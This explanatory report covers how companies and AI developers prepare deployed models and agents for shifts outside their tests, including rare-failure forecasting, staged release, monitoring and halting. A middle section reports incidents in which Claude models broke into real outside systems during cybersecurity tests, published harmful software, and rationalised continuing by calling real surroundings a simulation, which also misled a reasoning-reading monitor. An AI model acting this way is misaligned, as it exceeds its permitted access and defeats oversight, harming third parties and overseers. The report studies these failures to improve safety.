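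Regulators can relax their requirements in an emergency. In March 2020 the FDA published a policy saying it would not object if companies made limited changes to certain patient monitors without a new application. Article 46 of the AI Act similarly lets European authorities allow a high-risk system into use for a limited time before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. A company can ask for such help but can't count on getting it in the first days of a shift. In early December 2026, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act.

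Restricting a system or switching it off is usually the fastest lawful response. Waymo did not need approval to suspend its service during the power cut, and the University of Michigan switched off its own sepsis alerts. Rules that slow retraining make the fallback more important, because the service may depend on it for months instead of days.

A manufacturer can still write some emergency measures into a routine plan. The plan could include a range of alert thresholds, a return to an earlier version, and a recalibration that needs only a few dozen cases, each with its own test. Measures with looser tests should have narrower permitted uses and earlier expiry dates, much as the bank guidance pairs early use with limits and closer monitoring. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept a broad emergency section, so the manufacturer should ask before the first application.

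For each scenario on its list, a company can also write down who has to approve each response and how long the last few approvals took. If they took 50, 63 and 266 days, the fallback should be able to last 266 days.

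## Preparing general-purpose models and agents for conditions outside their tests

The grocery company's stock model performs one task using a short list of inputs. Suppose the company also adds to its app an assistant built on a general-purpose language model rented from an AI developer. Customers can ask the assistant about a missing loaf, a nut allergy or their children's homework. If the assistant is an agent, meaning it can act through software tools, it can also look up orders and pay refunds.

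The earlier methods fit this assistant poorly because they mostly assume a fixed task. Group DRO needs named groups, CUSUM needs a stream of outcomes marked right or wrong, and reweighting needs test data that already include the kinds of cases that will come up later. Nobody can list everything customers might type, and staff may disagree about whether an answer was good.

### What counts as a shift and a worst case

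The assistant's deployment domain can change in at least four ways:

- **New uses:** Customers discover that the assistant gives advice on medicines, and thousands start asking for it. This is covariate shift, towards requests that the company's tests may not contain at all.
- **New tools or autonomy:** Once the assistant can pay refunds, a misread complaint leads to a wrong payment instead of a wrong sentence. The requests can stay exactly the same while the loss from each mistake rises.
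- **A new model:** The developer replaces the model behind the service. Customers and shops haven't changed, but the company's test results describe a model that it no longer uses.
- **New events:** A brand of peanut butter is recalled in July, and the model's training data end in June. The question "Is this safe to eat?" now needs a different answer, which is concept shift. A live list of recalls would help, much as live sales figures help the stock model.

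A shift here therefore means any change in the requests, tools, facts or model that makes earlier test results a poor guide.

Worst-case risk is an expected loss, which averages over requests, but a model that answers billions of requests can do serious harm with one answer. Developers therefore also want to know the risk from the single worst request. Even conditional value at risk may not reveal that risk, because it averages over the worst fraction of requests, and 1% of a billion requests is ten million. Worst-case risk equals the risk from the single worst request if the uncertainty set contains every possible mix of requests, because the worst mix then consists of that request alone.

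The company can list the actions its assistant can take, even though it can't list every request customers might make. If ordinary software outside the model limits refunds to £20 each and 500 a day, the assistant can pay out at most £10,000 a day, however much the requests change. These limits don't prevent harmful answers, such as a wrong answer about an allergy.

### Consistency on easy questions

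*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%. But when the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

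An average score doesn't distinguish random errors from consistent ones. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer 3% of the time, at random, and another always fails on the same 3% of questions. Both score 97% on a single try. If they have to answer each question correctly four times, the first succeeds on about 89% of questions (0.97⁴) and the second still succeeds on 97%. Asking several times and taking the most common answer removes most random errors but no consistent ones. A stress test can find the questions a model consistently gets wrong, so that a company can send them to staff.

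Consistency matters more for agents, because their tasks may have many steps. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 50 steps without an error 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of completing all 50, it would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time. However, agents can sometimes correct their own mistakes. Kelly and colleagues tested only single answers, so their evidence on agents is indirect.

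The benchmark also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It is closer to a stress test than to a sample of ordinary use. For planners, the most useful finding may be that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did on text. The grocery company should therefore worry more about an assistant that inspects photos of damaged fruit than about one that reads complaints.

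Safety tests have the same weakness. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that prompts that pass one to three tries often produce occasional failures when testers repeat them many more times. Models that looked about equally safe in the short test had quite different failure rates in the long one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

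Testing for very rare failures takes many tries. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 tries, a tester needs about 300,000 random tries without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) presents a more efficient way to estimate such error rates, but demonstrates it only on fairly small models and school maths problems.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs, to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. Their method has four steps:

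1. For each test query, estimate p, the chance that the model's answer is harmful. A tester can draw many answers to the same query or, for one specific sentence, calculate its probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each chance to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to how rare it is, such as one query in 100 or one in 1,000.
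4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, and the line through its ten highest scores gives the first two rows of this table. The last two rows are forecasts.

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 1 in 3 |

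Each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent. If the tester had drawn only one answer per query, the test would have had about a 98% chance of showing no harmful answers. But if this trend continues, 100,000 queries would produce about five harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance that any single query among 90,000 would elicit such information, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That margin is wide, but it is enough to tell a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred one. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the chance 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

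The forecast depends on only ten queries, so it varies with which queries happen to be in the sample. The simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, far short of the billions of queries that popular models receive.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, which is a more basic limit. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but accept that attackers adapt and people use models in new settings. They also suggest tracking the highest score during deployment so that developers can update the forecast as conditions change.

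### When the test lacks the dangerous kind of prompt

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same forecast on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true chance of failure was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

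One cause of such errors is a rare kind of prompt that the test happens to miss. To study this problem, the researchers built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.32% of the prompts were strong attacks. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If a model's answers to common prompts carry little information about its answers to rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common prompts can avoid these errors.

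Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecaster. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, used the test to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. Because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse, they blocked the part of each adjustment that would have raised a prompt's risk score. An earlier version of the training without this block improved the forecast but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to over 50%.

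They then drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families. The table converts their average squared errors into the typical factor by which the forecast differed from the true chance.

| Test and deployment prompts | Typical error before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of families | 57 times | 1.8 times |
| Different families | about 5,200 times | 4.7 times |

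By the researchers' own measure, training helped about as much when the families differed as when they didn't. But training used the same split between families as the final check, so the researchers had anticipated the shift. They state that this experiment doesn't test an unforeseen shift.

The evidence from real prompts is also weaker. In the first training runs on the toxic prompts, the models' replies to ordinary questions became strings of asterisks. A gentler version of the training, tried on a small model, kept its replies normal and cut the squared error to about a third. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows how the method would work on leading models.

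Schwarzer and Niekum also prove a result that limits every method of this kind. Two distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence or Wasserstein distance and still have very different worst scores once the deployment is large enough. Suppose a new kind of attack grows from one request in a billion to one in a million. The KL divergence is about 0.000006, compared with 0.154 for the change that broke the stock model in the reverse stress test. Yet a service with a billion requests a day would go from about one such attack a day to a thousand.

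### Models that misjudged where they were

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The question was how they would respond as evidence of the connection built up.

The models responded badly in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real, and published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full copy. It later recognised the mistake and stopped, but in most reruns from similar points it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company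 but assumed it was part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models seemed to think they were in a simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on the models' own accounts. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's actions hardly changed, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

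Training may have contributed to Mythos 5's judgment that it was in a simulation. Anthropic notes that many of its training tasks are simulations, which could bias a model towards that conclusion. As in label shift, the right conclusion depends on the base rate. Evidence that is 100 times more likely in a real setting than in a simulation raises the probability that the setting is real to only 9% if one task in 1,000 is real, but to 99% if half are. Training can't be the whole explanation, though, because fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to judge them to be real.

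An agent's mistaken belief about its surroundings matters less if the agent follows a cautious rule for acting. Stopping to ask wastes one test if the setting is simulated, while carrying on can harm strangers if it is real. To minimize its maximum regret, an agent should therefore treat any system it can reach as real until someone shows otherwise.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem. Mythos 5 had scored about as well as an earlier model on the alignment tests used at the time, within the usual variation between training runs. None of those tests had paired a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real.

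Anthropic has since added such tests. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. This is a large improvement, but the newer models acted harmfully only when they described the setting as simulated, which it was. The result is therefore uncertain evidence of what they would do on the real internet. The company says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

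The incidents also revealed a weakness in monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it was also misled by the reasoning's references to a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that relies on the model's description of its surroundings can fail for the same reason as the model.

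### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can't foresee every condition a new model will meet, so they limit its exposure to the world at first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI and Anthropic also give some models to selected partners first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

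Releasing a model in stages makes forecasting easier, because a developer that expands use tenfold at a time has to extend the line in the earlier example by only one row before it can check the forecast. But rare failures still go unseen in small stages. If partners send a million requests without a serious failure, the true rate could still be about three per million, or 3,000 failures a day at a billion daily requests. Partners may also use the model differently from the public, so a wider release can itself change the conditions the model operates in.

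OpenAI says it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is evidence that a review can stop a release, but it doesn't show how much harm the delay prevented. No developer has released the same model with and without such a delay to compare the results.

Staged release also depends on the early stages being safe, but Anthropic's four incidents all happened during testing. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Before that, it had cut most connections, kept a few for purposes such as logging, and then had AI agents attack the ones that remained. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. The company fixed the weaknesses. The exercise is good evidence that containment is worth testing,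 and a reason to doubt containment that has not been tested by attack.

### Testing on recent use

A developer can also build its tests from what people and agents have recently done with the model. Such tests pick up new uses nobody thought to list. In a post on models that work on long tasks, OpenAI describes adding new safeguards and then replaying a small set of internal cases in which a model had taken actions it should not have. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

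Testing a safeguard on real incidents gives better evidence than testing it on invented ones. But this set of incidents was small, the company graded its own results, and a safeguard built after an incident ought to catch that incident. A fairer test would use incidents that happened after the company finished the safeguard.

The grocery company can do something similar at little cost. It could keep 200 recent conversations, add new ones every week, and run them several times on each new model the developer offers. If the contract lets the company keep the old version for a while, it can compare the two before switching.

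### Halting and rolling back

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rule OpenAI adopted in August for responding quickly when a model does something dangerous. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

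An hour is short compared with the runs in Anthropic's incidents, which each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, but it can be too long to prevent damage. The harmful software from Mythos 5 was publicly available for less than an hour, and 15 systems still installed it. Only an automatic block could reliably have acted sooner. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour in tests on the incidents. OpenAI was still developing automatic shutdown in September, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*.

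OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and its most advanced training again in late September. These pauses show that the company can halt its own work, but because both followed incidents, they are not evidence that it can stop early enough to prevent one.

Rolling back to an earlier model doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Operators can reclaim a refund with some effort, but they can't take back a sent email or a leaked file. They therefore need to record every action the agent takes and require a delay or human approval before any action they can't reverse.

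A halt also abruptly changes conditions for everyone who depends on the model. If the developer switches it off at noon, every business that rents it needs its fallback at the same moment, and the grocery company may find that the rival model it planned to use is overloaded. The company should have enough staff, or a simple enough set of fixed replies, to manage without either model.
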